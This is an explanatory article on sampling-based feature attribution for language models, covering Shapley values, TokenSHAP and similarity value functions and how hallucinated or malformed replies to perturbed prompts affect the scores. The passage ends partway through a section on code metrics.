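# How hallucinated and malformed outputs affect sampling-based feature attribution for language models

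## How attribution by sampling works

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number for its influence on that output. Researchers first developed these methods for models that sort inputs into classes or predict a quantity, and later applied them to large language models, which take a text (the prompt) and write a text in return. In attribution by sampling, an analyst runs the model on many versions of the prompt, each with different parts deleted, and works out from the outputs how much each part mattered. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

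Suppose a model receives the prompt "Name the three largest planets. Answer as a JSON array. My sister keeps bees." The prompt consists of a task, a format instruction (JSON is a common notation for data, and an array is a list in square brackets) and an unrelated sentence. The model replies with an array containing Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. This reply is the base answer, and the aim is to explain it.

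### From a prompt to a table of values

The analyst first splits the prompt into features, the units that will receive scores. Here the features are the three sentences. Features can also be single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads, but such small units cause problems. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source library that lets users define features as words, phrases or whole sentences, and explains why with a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Deleting the token "Palm" places the man in a city that does not exist, which may affect the model's output in unexpected ways.

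The analyst next forms coalitions, which are sets of features that stay in the prompt. The text that results from each coalition is a perturbed prompt. Three features give eight coalitions, from the empty prompt to the full one. The analyst sends each perturbed prompt to the model and turns each reply into a number with a value function, such as the reply's similarity to the base answer. The values below are invented for illustration.

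| Features kept | A reply the model might give | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | a greeting | 0 |
| task | a sentence naming Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus | 0.6 |
| format | a sample array, which happens to list planets | 0.4 |
| bees | some remarks on beekeeping | 0 |
| task, format | the base answer | 1 |
| task, bees | a sentence naming Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus | 0.6 |
| format, bees | an array of facts about bees | 0.1 |
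| all three | the base answer | 1 |

The last step combines these numbers into one attribution score per feature. Most of the mathematics concerns this step, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the value function to be often the most important choice in the procedure.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for combining the values comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write N for the set of all n features, S for a coalition without feature i, and v(S) for the value of that coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is

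$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the marginal contribution of feature i, which is the change in value when it joins the coalition S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i when all features arrive in random order, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all arrival orders.

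The three features can be added in six orders. The bee sentence changes the value in only one of them, where adding it after the format instruction and before the task lowers the value from 0.4 to 0.1. Its Shapley value is the average change over all six orders, which is −0.3 divided by 6, or −0.05. The same calculation gives 0.70 for the task and 0.35 for the format instruction.

These three scores add up to 1, the difference between the full prompt's value and the empty prompt's. The rule guarantees this property, called efficiency. Symmetry means that two features receive equal scores if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player property means that a feature receives a score of zero if it never changes any coalition's value. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these three properties and linearity, which means that adding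 two value functions adds their scores.

Language models complicate the efficiency guarantee. An empty prompt still yields a reply, so Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, measure efficiency from the empty prompt's value instead of from zero. A more serious difficulty is that a model's output is usually partly random. Each coalition's value enters the full calculation several times, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign, and efficiency depends on those terms cancelling. They may not cancel if the analyst queries the model afresh each time, because the replies may differ. Naudot and colleagues show that storing one reply per coalition and reusing it restores the guarantee. With fresh queries, symmetry and the null-player property hold only with respect to the observed values. For example, a feature scores zero if adding it never changes those values, but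 a sentence with no effect on the model's behaviour can still get a non-zero score because two random replies happened to differ.

### Leave-one-out and the linear fit

Leave-one-out, a rule that takes much less computation, compares the full prompt with the prompt minus a single feature. In the example it gives 0.9 to the task, 0.4 to the format instruction and 0 to the bees. The sum is 1.3, so efficiency fails. Naudot and colleagues prove the failure with a smaller case, in which the value is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature reduces the value to 0, so leave-one-out credits each with 1, for a total of 2. When features are redundant, leave-one-out can instead give too little credit. If a prompt gives the same instruction twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, in which case both copies score zero even though the model followed the instruction.

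Another family of methods fits a simple formula to the table of values. LIME, a method from 2016, draws perturbed versions of an input, weights each by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear function in which every feature adds a fixed amount when present. Those amounts are the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weights are heuristic and do not in general recover the Shapley values. They then derived weights that do, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. A coalition of s features out of n receives the weight

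$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The expression is infinite for the empty and the full prompt, so in practice the fitted function must match those two values exactly. With three features, the six remaining coalitions all have weight 1/3. The least-squares fit then gives each feature the midpoint between its value alone and its leave-one-out score: 0.75 for the task, 0.40 for the format instruction and 0 for the bees. These sum to 1.15, so the exact-match condition lowers each by 0.05, to 0.70, 0.35 and −0.05, which are again the Shapley values. In longer prompts the weights are far from equal. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

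An exact calculation needs a value for every coalition, and n features have 2^n coalitions. Three features therefore need 8 values, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features for models in general. When a language model has to write a full reply for every coalition, the computation becomes demanding well below twenty features.

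Analysts therefore evaluate only a sample of coalitions. To estimate the Shapley value, they can draw random orders of arrival, add the features one at a time, and average the change in output from adding each feature. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn. Kernel SHAP instead fits its linear function to a sample of coalitions. Both methods produce scores with sampling error, which comes from leaving most coalitions out.

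### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts this approach to free-text replies. The algorithm records the model's reply to the full prompt, then builds all n leave-one-out prompts and a random selection of other coalitions. A sampling ratio between 0 and 1 determines how many other coalitions it adds. The model replies to every perturbed prompt, and the value of each reply is its similarity to the original reply. For each feature, the algorithm takes the mean similarity over the coalitions that contain it and subtracts the mean over those that do not. Finally, it normalises the scores.

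The published pseudocode sets the number of coalitions to the *minimum* of n and the sampling ratio times (2^n − 1), which would never add a random coalition. This looks like a mistake, because the description in the text requires the maximum. With the maximum, ten features at a ratio of 0.1 lead to 102 perturbed prompts, 92 of them random. Twenty features at the same ratio lead to more than 100,000, because the number of prompts still grows exponentially when the ratio is fixed.

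The difference of means is not, in general, an estimate of the Shapley value, however many coalitions the analyst samples, although Horovicz and Goldshmidt present it as one. Wang and Jia (2022) studied the same calculation in *Data Banzhaf*, where it is used to score training examples. They show that if every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, the difference of means estimates the Banzhaf value, another index from game theory. They also prove that no other way of drawing coalitions makes it an estimate of the Shapley value.

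In the Shapley formula, a coalition of size s counts towards the score of each member and against the score of each non-member. With n features, the ratio of the first weight to the second is (n − s)/s, which varies with the size of the coalition. In a difference of means, the ratio is the same for coalitions of every size. The two methods therefore conflict only when there are three or more features.

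The Banzhaf value averages marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, it lacks the efficiency property because of these fixed weights, but it keeps symmetry and the null-player property. If the value is 1 when all s features are present and 0 otherwise, the closed forms in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) give each feature a Shapley value of 1/s and a Banzhaf value of (1/2)^(s−1). These are 1/3 and 1/4 for three features, and 1/10 and 1/512 for ten.

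TokenSHAP does not sample coalitions uniformly either, because it always includes the leave-one-out prompts. At a sampling ratio of 0, it uses only these prompts. Each feature's difference of means then equals its leave-one-out score minus the average leave-one-out score, all multiplied by n/(n − 1). The features keep their leave-one-out ranking, but their scores sum to zero, and a feature with no leave-one-out effect gets a negative score. The table applies each rule to the planet prompt, before any normalisation.

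| Feature | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Difference of means, all eight coalitions | Difference of means, leave-one-out prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| task | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| format | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.325 | −0.05 |
| bees | −0.05 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.65 |
| sum | 1 | 1.30 | 0.925 | 0 |

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how their scores change with the sampling ratio by comparing them with what they call the true Shapley values. With the leave-one-out prompts included, agreement was fairly stable at low ratios. Sampling a few extra coalitions, at a ratio of about 0.2, could add noise without much gain in accuracy, but agreement improved from 0.4 upwards. The paper does not give a separate formula for the reference scores. If they were calculated as the same difference of means over every coalition, the test shows that the sampled scores converge to that quantity, which is a weaker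 result than convergence to the Shapley values.

### Free text in place of a label

The value function is easy to define for a classifier. A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative can output only those labels, and it returns a probability for "positive" whatever text it receives, so every coalition gets the same kind of number. That number can still be misleading. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that deleting words tends to produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that models can remain highly confident when the remaining text is nonsense.

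Language models can be treated the same way, up to a point. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. For each perturbed prompt, the library of Miglani and colleagues computes the log probability that the model would produce a fixed target text. The model writes no new replies, so none can be hallucinated or malformed. However, this method requires token probabilities, and the blog post reports that providers of some commercial models disclose none, while others disclose only those of the most likely tokens.

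TokenSHAP and llmSHAP let the model write a reply to each perturbed prompt, then compare the replies. A reply can be anything, including a request for clarification, a refusal or a list about something else. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) states that no well-founded theory of Shapley values for such open-ended text is known. This is slightly overstated, since the properties proved by Naudot and colleagues hold for any fixed table of values. However, the proofs don't establish whether each value in the table measures the right thing.

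The bee sentence's score of −0.05 comes entirely from one comparison, between an array of planets and an array of facts about bees. The model made up both arrays because the prompt no longer contained a task. When the task was present, the bee sentence made no difference. It is therefore unclear whether the −0.05 describes how the model arrived at the base answer or only how it behaves without a task.

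## What counts as a degraded output, and when it is an error

A degraded output is a reply to a perturbed prompt that is malformed, hallucinated or off-task. The two invented arrays behind the bee sentence's score of −0.05 count as degraded, even though they were valid JSON and would pass any automatic check. Whether a degraded output's value is wrong depends on what the analyst wants that value to measure.

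### The kinds of degraded output

A malformed output lacks the form that the original task requires. Examples include code that does not parse, an array without its closing bracket, an empty reply, and a phrase that repeats until the length limit. A program can detect most malformed outputs. Models sometimes give malformed replies to intact prompts, so deletion isn't always the cause. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) lists ordinary questions, such as how to take good star photos, for which a model's most likely reply was empty. For a prompt about getting a new puppy, LLaMA-7B's most likely reply was an exact copy of the prompt. An analyst who finds malformed replies should therefore check how often the full prompt also produces them.

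A hallucinated output is fluent text whose content the perturbed prompt neither states nor asks for. If a model receives only "Answer as a JSON array" and returns a list of planets, the list is hallucinated, even though every planet in it exists. This differs from the word's usual meaning, a false statement, because the source of the content matters more for attribution than its truth. Invented content can resemble the base answer and so receive a high value.

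An off-task output is coherent and may be accurate, but it does something other than the original task. One example is the remarks on beekeeping that the model produces when given only the bee sentence. These categories overlap. An array of bee facts is off-task, and it is also hallucinated if nobody asked for facts.

A refusal or a request for clarification is harder to classify. Suppose the model receives only the format instruction and replies, "Which items should the array contain?" This reply does not perform the original task and bears little resemblance to the base answer. But it is arguably the best possible reply to the prompt the model received, so a degraded output is not always a mistake by the model.

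Decoding noise is the variation between replies to the same prompt, so an analyst can detect it by sending the prompt again. If a prompt containing only the format instruction yields a list of planets on one run and a list of colours on the next, the difference between the lists is decoding noise, but the invention of a list is not, because it happens every time. Making the model always choose its most likely next token removes most of the variation, but the model still invents a list.

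Degraded outputs are different from sampling error, which comes from leaving coalitions out. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by two separate choices: how to remove a feature's information, and how to estimate the Shapley values with a feasible amount of computation. Degraded outputs come from the removal and sampling error from the estimation. The planet example used all eight coalitions, so it had no sampling error, but it still contained invented arrays.

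An output error is the difference between the value a coalition received and the value it should have received under a stated ideal. Without a stated ideal, we cannot tell whether a degraded output caused an error.

### Why deletion produces them

Deleting parts of a prompt can remove information needed for the task. For example, the remaining text might be "Answer as a JSON array", a normal English sentence that appears in many real prompts but doesn't specify what the array should contain. The model's output must then be a guess, a clarifying question or a refusal.

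Deletion can also leave text unlike anything in ordinary writing. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because it does not come from the distribution of the model's training data. Removing single tokens at random often has this effect, and removing whole sentences does so less often. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that models process natural and machine-generated prompts differently at every internal stage, and suggests that models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language. With OPT-1.3b, the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", placed after a place name, even retrieved the place's continent better than sensible English prompts did. But an optimisation procedure found that string, and random deletion has no such guidance.

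An unnatural prompt also doesn't always produce a visibly bad reply. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model gave the same answer with higher confidence when the question became nonsense, so a check for degraded outputs would miss this case.

### What experiments with corrupted prompts found

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted 300 passages in six ways and compared what models generated from the original and corrupted versions. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their results for GPT-2. Output divergence is the edit distance between the two generated texts, scaled so that 0 means identical. Negative log-likelihood, which was 3.92 without corruption, is lower when the model predicts text more confidently.

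| Corruption | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Divergence at 50% | Negative log-likelihood at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 6.7 |
| keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 7.0 |
| random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 6.1 |
| shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.9 |

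Changing one character in twenty altered more than half of the output by this measure. Random tokens and random words changed the output about equally, but random tokens reduced the model's confidence far more, so how much the output changes is a poor guide to how badly the corruption disrupted the model. In all six models, substitutions an algorithm chose to maximize disruption did more damage than random substitutions at the same positions. None of the six corruptions is a deletion, so the figures show how sensitive outputs can be, but not how often outputs degrade during attribution.

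Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a much smaller change by adding one word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word was polite, random ("banana", "giraffe") or insulting to various degrees. Seven models answered each question with their single most likely token, which largely excludes decoding noise. A random word cut accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 24.4% to 15.7% for Gemma-2-2B, and from 64.7% to 60.3% for GPT-5-nano. The drop was statistically significant in six of the seven models.

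Random words lowered accuracy more than the most toxic words did in six of the seven models, although the paper emphasises toxic language. This result suggests that a word can lower accuracy merely by being out of place. Limiting answers to one token probably exaggerates the damage, since the effects were smaller and mostly non-significant when the models could answer freely. This matters for TokenSHAP and similar methods, which use full replies.

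Neither experiment can separate the effect of missing information from that of unnatural form. Hase, Xie and Bansal came closer in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) by removing the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to classify sentences. If only the lost information mattered, the method of removal should make little difference. In one comparison, however, accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower when they replaced the tokens' internal representations with zeros than when they replaced the tokens with a mask token. Accuracy was also up to 4.7 points lower when they cut the tokens out of the text, as TokenSHAP does, than when they blocked the model's attention to them.

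Hase and colleagues then trained models on inputs with most of their tokens removed. Accuracy on such inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Much of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the inputs being unfamiliar, although the retrained models may also have learned to use clues in the remaining tokens.

### Noise or evidence: three cases

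If removing the task makes a model invent one, the invention could be noise, evidence that the task mattered, or partly both, as in the planet example. The format instruction scored 0.4 alone and 1 together with the task, so the task changed the reply. But the 0.4 depends on what the model put in its sample array. If it had listed colours, the value might have been 0.1, as it was for the bee facts, and the task's contribution would have been 0.9 instead of 0.6, even though the task played the same role in the base answer.

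An invented task can also be a good inference. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) examines how models answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the choices. Given the skeletal, digestive, endocrine and reproductive systems, one model invented a question about which system produces hormones and correctly chose the endocrine system. Annotators judged some invented questions to match the originals. In such cases, a high value for the coalition without the question is correct, because the choices themselves reveal what the question was.

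A prompt from *BenchMarker* (2026) could help distinguish inference from luck. With it, a model answers a multiple-choice question using only the choices and guesses the missing question. A second prompt has a model judge whether someone who knew the answer to the guessed question could probably answer the original. Analysts could apply the same check to perturbed prompts by having the model state the task it inferred.

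Suppose the prompt is "Double every number in this list: [3, 1, 2]" and the features are single tokens. Without the first comma, the model may copy the omission and return [6 2, 4], which a JSON parser would reject. It may also read the first two digits as 31 and return [62, 4], which is well formed but wrong. The comma affects the output in both cases, so it should get a high score if the analyst wants to know what the model needs in order to return a usable list. If the analyst wants to know where the numbers in the reply came from, a high score is misleading, because [6 2, 4] still contains all three correct numbers.

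The comma also has no meaning apart from the list around it. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), which presents an attribution method called FeatureSHAP, acknowledges that features of code often depend on one another and proposes an extension to account for this. Treating the whole list as one feature would avoid the broken prompt but make the explanation less detailed.

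In the last case, the model treats an irrelevant sentence as an instruction. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an email whose footer reads "Reply STOP to unsubscribe". The model ignores the footer when the request for a summary is present, but may reply "STOP" when the analyst deletes the request. Leave-one-out scores the footer by deleting it while the request is still present, so the footer gets a score of zero. The Shapley value also includes coalitions without the request, so the footer's effect in those coalitions counts toward its score.

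An analyst can learn from the reply "STOP" how the model behaves without other instructions, but almost nothing about how it wrote the summary. Of the three cases, this one gives the analyst the best reason to treat the output as noise. But a developer worried that text in emails could take control of the model would still want to know about the reply.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers had already argued over this choice for models that take a fixed list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's age and income. The proof that the Shapley value is unique could not settle the argument, because it applies only after someone has chosen a value function. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same model can therefore have many Shapley values.

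The argument concerns what to put in place of the features that a coalition leaves out. Write f for the model, x for the input under explanation, and X for a random input from the data. Subscript S marks the features that the coalition keeps, and the barred subscript marks the rest. The two main candidates are

$$v_{\text{model}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{data}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

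The interventional and observational values both keep the applicant's known features and average the model's output over possible values of the others. The interventional value draws the others from the whole population regardless of the known features, so it might combine an age of 20 with a 30-year career. The observational value draws them only from people who share the known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes explanations based on the interventional value as true to the model and those based on the observational value as true to the data.

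*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to argue for being true to the model. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. At (1, 1), knowing either input reveals the other, so the observational value is 1 for every coalition with at least one feature and 1/2 for the empty coalition. The second input's Shapley value is then (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, even though the model never uses it. Under the interventional value, its Shapley value is 0. The paper concludes that an explanation of a program should describe what happens when someone changes the program's inputs, regardless of correlations in the outside world.

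They support this with experiments on linear models, in which the interventional scores had smaller errors. These experiments are weaker evidence than the example because their correct score, each coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, is exactly the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

The opposing argument is that interventional values depend on inputs the model was not designed or trained to handle. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to predict "dog" when many random pixels are black. If the analyst removes features by blackening pixels, this tendency could strongly affect the explanation of a real dog picture. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem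 and measure its consequences on artificial data.

One experiment used 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features clustered around the same value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. An outlier detector identified these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features. Interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational explanations failed far less often.

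A defender of interventional values could reply that the detector was right to flag the combined points, since combining features from different points creates new outliers, as Frye and colleagues themselves observe. The resulting scores describe the detector's behaviour accurately, but they don't show what was odd about this particular point, which is what most people would want to know.

A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. Observational scores were similar for both networks. An organisation could therefore hide a model's bias from an interventional audit while hardly changing its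 decisions. Defenders of interventional scores reply that the adjusted network does not respond to the sex input and must infer sex from other features. Chen and colleagues agree that observational scores can expose such inferences, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis can too.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the use. In one test, hypothetical loan applicants changed their highest-scoring features to average values. Their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed interventional scores, because observational scores sometimes pointed to features that the model hardly used. In another test, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational scores recovered more of the 40, because they shared credit among correlated genes instead of giving it only to those that the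 model had selected. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional scores when the aim is to explain the model itself.

Hase and colleagues accept part of this view. They argue that when a single trained model's output changes after a deletion, the changed input is clearly the cause. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike any in training, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random values training started from. Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If the analyst removes a word by replacing it with a mask token, every explanation relies on the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the training data.

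Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, find that observational methods can also mislead, because they depend too heavily on the distribution of the data. Their compromise keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

The same two ideals apply to language models. To be true to the model, the analyst runs it on the perturbed prompt and accepts whatever it writes. The ideal value is the average over its possible replies, so decoding noise is the only output error. To be true to the data, the analyst would average the model's behaviour over complete prompts that contain the remaining text. Most real prompts that say "Answer as a JSON array" do not ask about planets, so the average similarity to the base answer might be about 0.1. Against that ideal, the planet array's value of 0.4 has an output error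 of 0.3. Nobody has the full distribution of prompts needed to calculate this average, but fluent replacements for the deleted text can approximate it.

The model-side ideal is therefore easier to apply when explaining a base answer, but its scores mix the model's response to the original task with how it usually behaves on incomplete prompts. An analyst who adopts this ideal can't count an invented task as an error. That is possible only for an analyst who wants to isolate what the original information contributed, and who must then specify what the model should have received instead.

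### SHAP and activation patching on Gemma-2-2B

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compares SHAP, a family of deletion-based methods for estimating Shapley values, with activation patching, which avoids incomplete prompts. The chat version of Gemma-2-2B had to judge whether a statement made sense. Each illogical statement had a logical counterpart that differed in only a few tokens, and the analysis included only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly.

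In activation patching, every input is a complete statement. The researchers first run the model on the original statement and store its internal states. They then run it on the counterpart, which changes the answer. Finally, they repeat this second run with one stored state copied in, for one token at one layer, and measure how far the probability of the original answer recovers. A large recovery means that the copied state carries information that matters for the answer.

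Yeo and colleagues counted how often each method gave the changed tokens a higher average score than the rest. Activation patching did so in nearly 95% of cases across both versions. SHAP did so in only 12% of cases when the input was the logical statement. The paper also reports 50% for SHAP across both versions, but it is unclear which cases make up that total. Yeo and colleagues attribute SHAP's poor result to the unfamiliar token combinations that deletion creates.

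The comparison gives only weak support for that explanation. Activation patching corrupts exactly the changed tokens and can measure effects only from the first of those tokens onwards. Copying the original states back into those positions undoes the corruption almost directly, so the method has an advantage on a test that rewards high scores for those tokens, whereas SHAP receives no information about which tokens changed. The changed tokens are also not necessarily the most important ones in every statement, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge. The model had only two possible answers, so the test did not involve free-text replies that could be hallucinated or malformed.

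In a smaller comparison in the same paper, which bears more directly on unnatural inputs, Yeo and colleagues corrupted the statements either by replacing tokens, which turned an illogical statement into a logical one, or by adding random noise to the tokens' internal representations. Replacement made the model switch its answer with confidence. Noise made it give both answers similar probabilities, which suggests it could no longer do the task properly. An analyst who saw only the drop in the original answer's probability could mistake this general disruption for the loss of one specific fact. To find out how much such disruption contributes to SHAP's scores, researchers would have to remove the same information in more and less natural ways and compare the results, as Hase and colleagues did for their classifiers' accuracy.

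## How an output becomes a number

A degraded output's value depends on the value function. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the base answer is "The capital of France is Paris". When parts of the prompt are missing, the model might reply "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which is true but answers a different question. It might also reply "Paris" or "Which country do you mean?" Several common value functions rank the Madrid reply first, although a sensible ranking would put "Paris" first.

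When outputs are degraded, it matters whether the value function has a floor, a fixed lowest value that it gives to all broken or unrelated replies. It also matters how much credit the function gives for boilerplate, the stock wording that right and wrong answers share, and whether it scores a wrong answer lower than a right answer in different words.

### Shared words

The simplest approach counts words. Write a_w for the number of times word w occurs in the base answer and b_w for the number of times it occurs in the reply. The cosine similarity of the two texts is

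$$\frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

The score is 1 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no words. The table shows the score for the three replies above and for some other replies a model might give.

| Reply | Kind of reply | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | answer to another question | 0.67 |
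| Paris | correct answer | 0.41 |
| Which country do you mean? | request for clarification | 0 |
| The capital of France is not Paris | contradiction | 0.93 |
| Paris is France of capital the | scrambled text | 1 |
| the the the the the | repetition | 0.41 |

The Madrid sentence scores higher than "Paris" because it repeats four of the base answer's six words, all four of them boilerplate. Deleting "France" from the prompt lowers the value by 0.33 if the model responds with an invented country and by 1 if it responds with a request for the country. The invented answer therefore makes "France" look less important.

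Similarity is zero only when the output shares no words with the base answer. An output that repeats "the" endlessly scores as high as the correct answer, and scrambling the words of the base answer doesn't lower its score. The similarity of an empty reply is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, but software usually returns 0.

TokenSHAP refines the word counts with TF-IDF, which multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer texts in a collection. Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't specify the collection. Suppose it consists of the base answer and the first three replies in the table, and the weight is log(N/n), where n of the N texts contain the word. "France", "Spain" and "Madrid" then count twice as much as the words that two texts share. The Madrid sentence drops to 0.38 and "Paris" to 0.33, so the gap between them almost closes.

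With this choice of collection, however, each value depends on the other replies, so a degraded output can change the values of unrelated coalitions. If four more coalitions produce off-task replies that share no words with these texts, the Madrid sentence's value rises from 0.38 to 0.51 because the extra replies make the boilerplate look rarer. Neither the sentence nor the base answer has changed. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list better value functions as future work, possibly with a language model as the judge.

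### Similarity of meaning

Other measures try to compare what the texts mean. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework for explaining summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text. Five of its six value functions need only the model's replies.

One of the five uses an embedding model, a small neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The value is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Unlike word counts, this method can score synonyms as similar. But the Paris and Madrid sentences share a subject and form, so they would probably score as similar too. The request for clarification would probably score above 0 because it is also about countries. An embedding model produces a list of numbers for any string, even a broken one,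 so garbled text isn't guaranteed a low value.

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. It gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, then pairs the token with the most similar one in the other text. Precision is the average similarity for the reply's tokens, and recall is the average for the base answer's tokens. MExGen uses F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

Length affects the score, as a simplified calculation shows. If each word is a token, and identical words have similarity 1 and different words 0, the Madrid sentence has a precision and recall of 4/6, so its F1 is 0.67. "Paris" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. Real embeddings give partial credit for related words, which raises the score for "Paris" a little but also raises the Madrid sentence's score, since "Spain" is similar to "France". Even a nonsensical reply usually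 gets some credit, because every token is paired with something.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with a diagram in which a model answers "Where was Beyoncé born?" from a short biography. The base answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. After a deletion, the model replies that she was born in Houston, which answers the question correctly but gets a similarity score of only 0.4. The reply "Not in the context" gets 0.01. The numbers appear to be illustrative, but a correct reply can score low because similarity measures compare it with the base answer, not with the question.

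Two more of MExGen's value functions, BARTScore and SUMM, give the reply to a second language model and measure how likely that model is to produce the base answer from it. The last one uses a model trained to judge entailment, or whether one text follows from another. It tests both directions and combines the results. In principle, this is the best of the five at separating wrong answers from reworded ones. "The capital of France is not Paris" contradicts the base answer, so it should get a very low score instead of 0.93. But entailment applies to statements, and it is unclear how the judging model would score a question, a single word or a broken fragment. MExGen also expresses the result as log-odds, which have no lower limit.

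### Distance between texts

In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a reply is from the base answer. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. For texts, each word is a point in embedding space and carries an equal share of the text's weight.

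In the example, each word of the base answer carries one sixth of the weight. Turning it into the Madrid sentence moves only two words, France to Spain and Paris to Madrid, while turning it into "Paris" moves the other five words to the position of "Paris". The wrong answer is therefore closer with any embedding that places countries near each other and capitals near each other. This version ignores word order, so scrambling the words again adds no distance. Broken replies also have no shared maximum distance, since the distance depends on which words they contain.

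The mathematical part of the gSMILE paper defines the distance between the model's full output distributions for the two prompts. But the procedure generates only one output per prompt and compares the embeddings of those two texts, so the measured distance includes decoding noise.

Dehghani and colleagues add a significance test. It pools the embeddings of both outputs, draws two random sets of the original sizes 100,000 times, and counts how often the random sets are further apart than the actual outputs. They exclude perturbed prompts for which this happens often. This filter is unlikely to remove degraded outputs, because an off-task reply is usually very different from the base answer and so passes the test. It instead removes prompts whose output hardly changed, which are evidence that the deleted words did not matter.

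### Code

Methods that explain generated code, such as FeatureSHAP, need a measure suited to programs. Strict syntax makes unrelated programs share many short sequences of tokens, so counting shared text gives a lot of credit for boilerplate. *CodeBLEU* (2020) addresses this by combining four comparisons between a program and a reference:

$$\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

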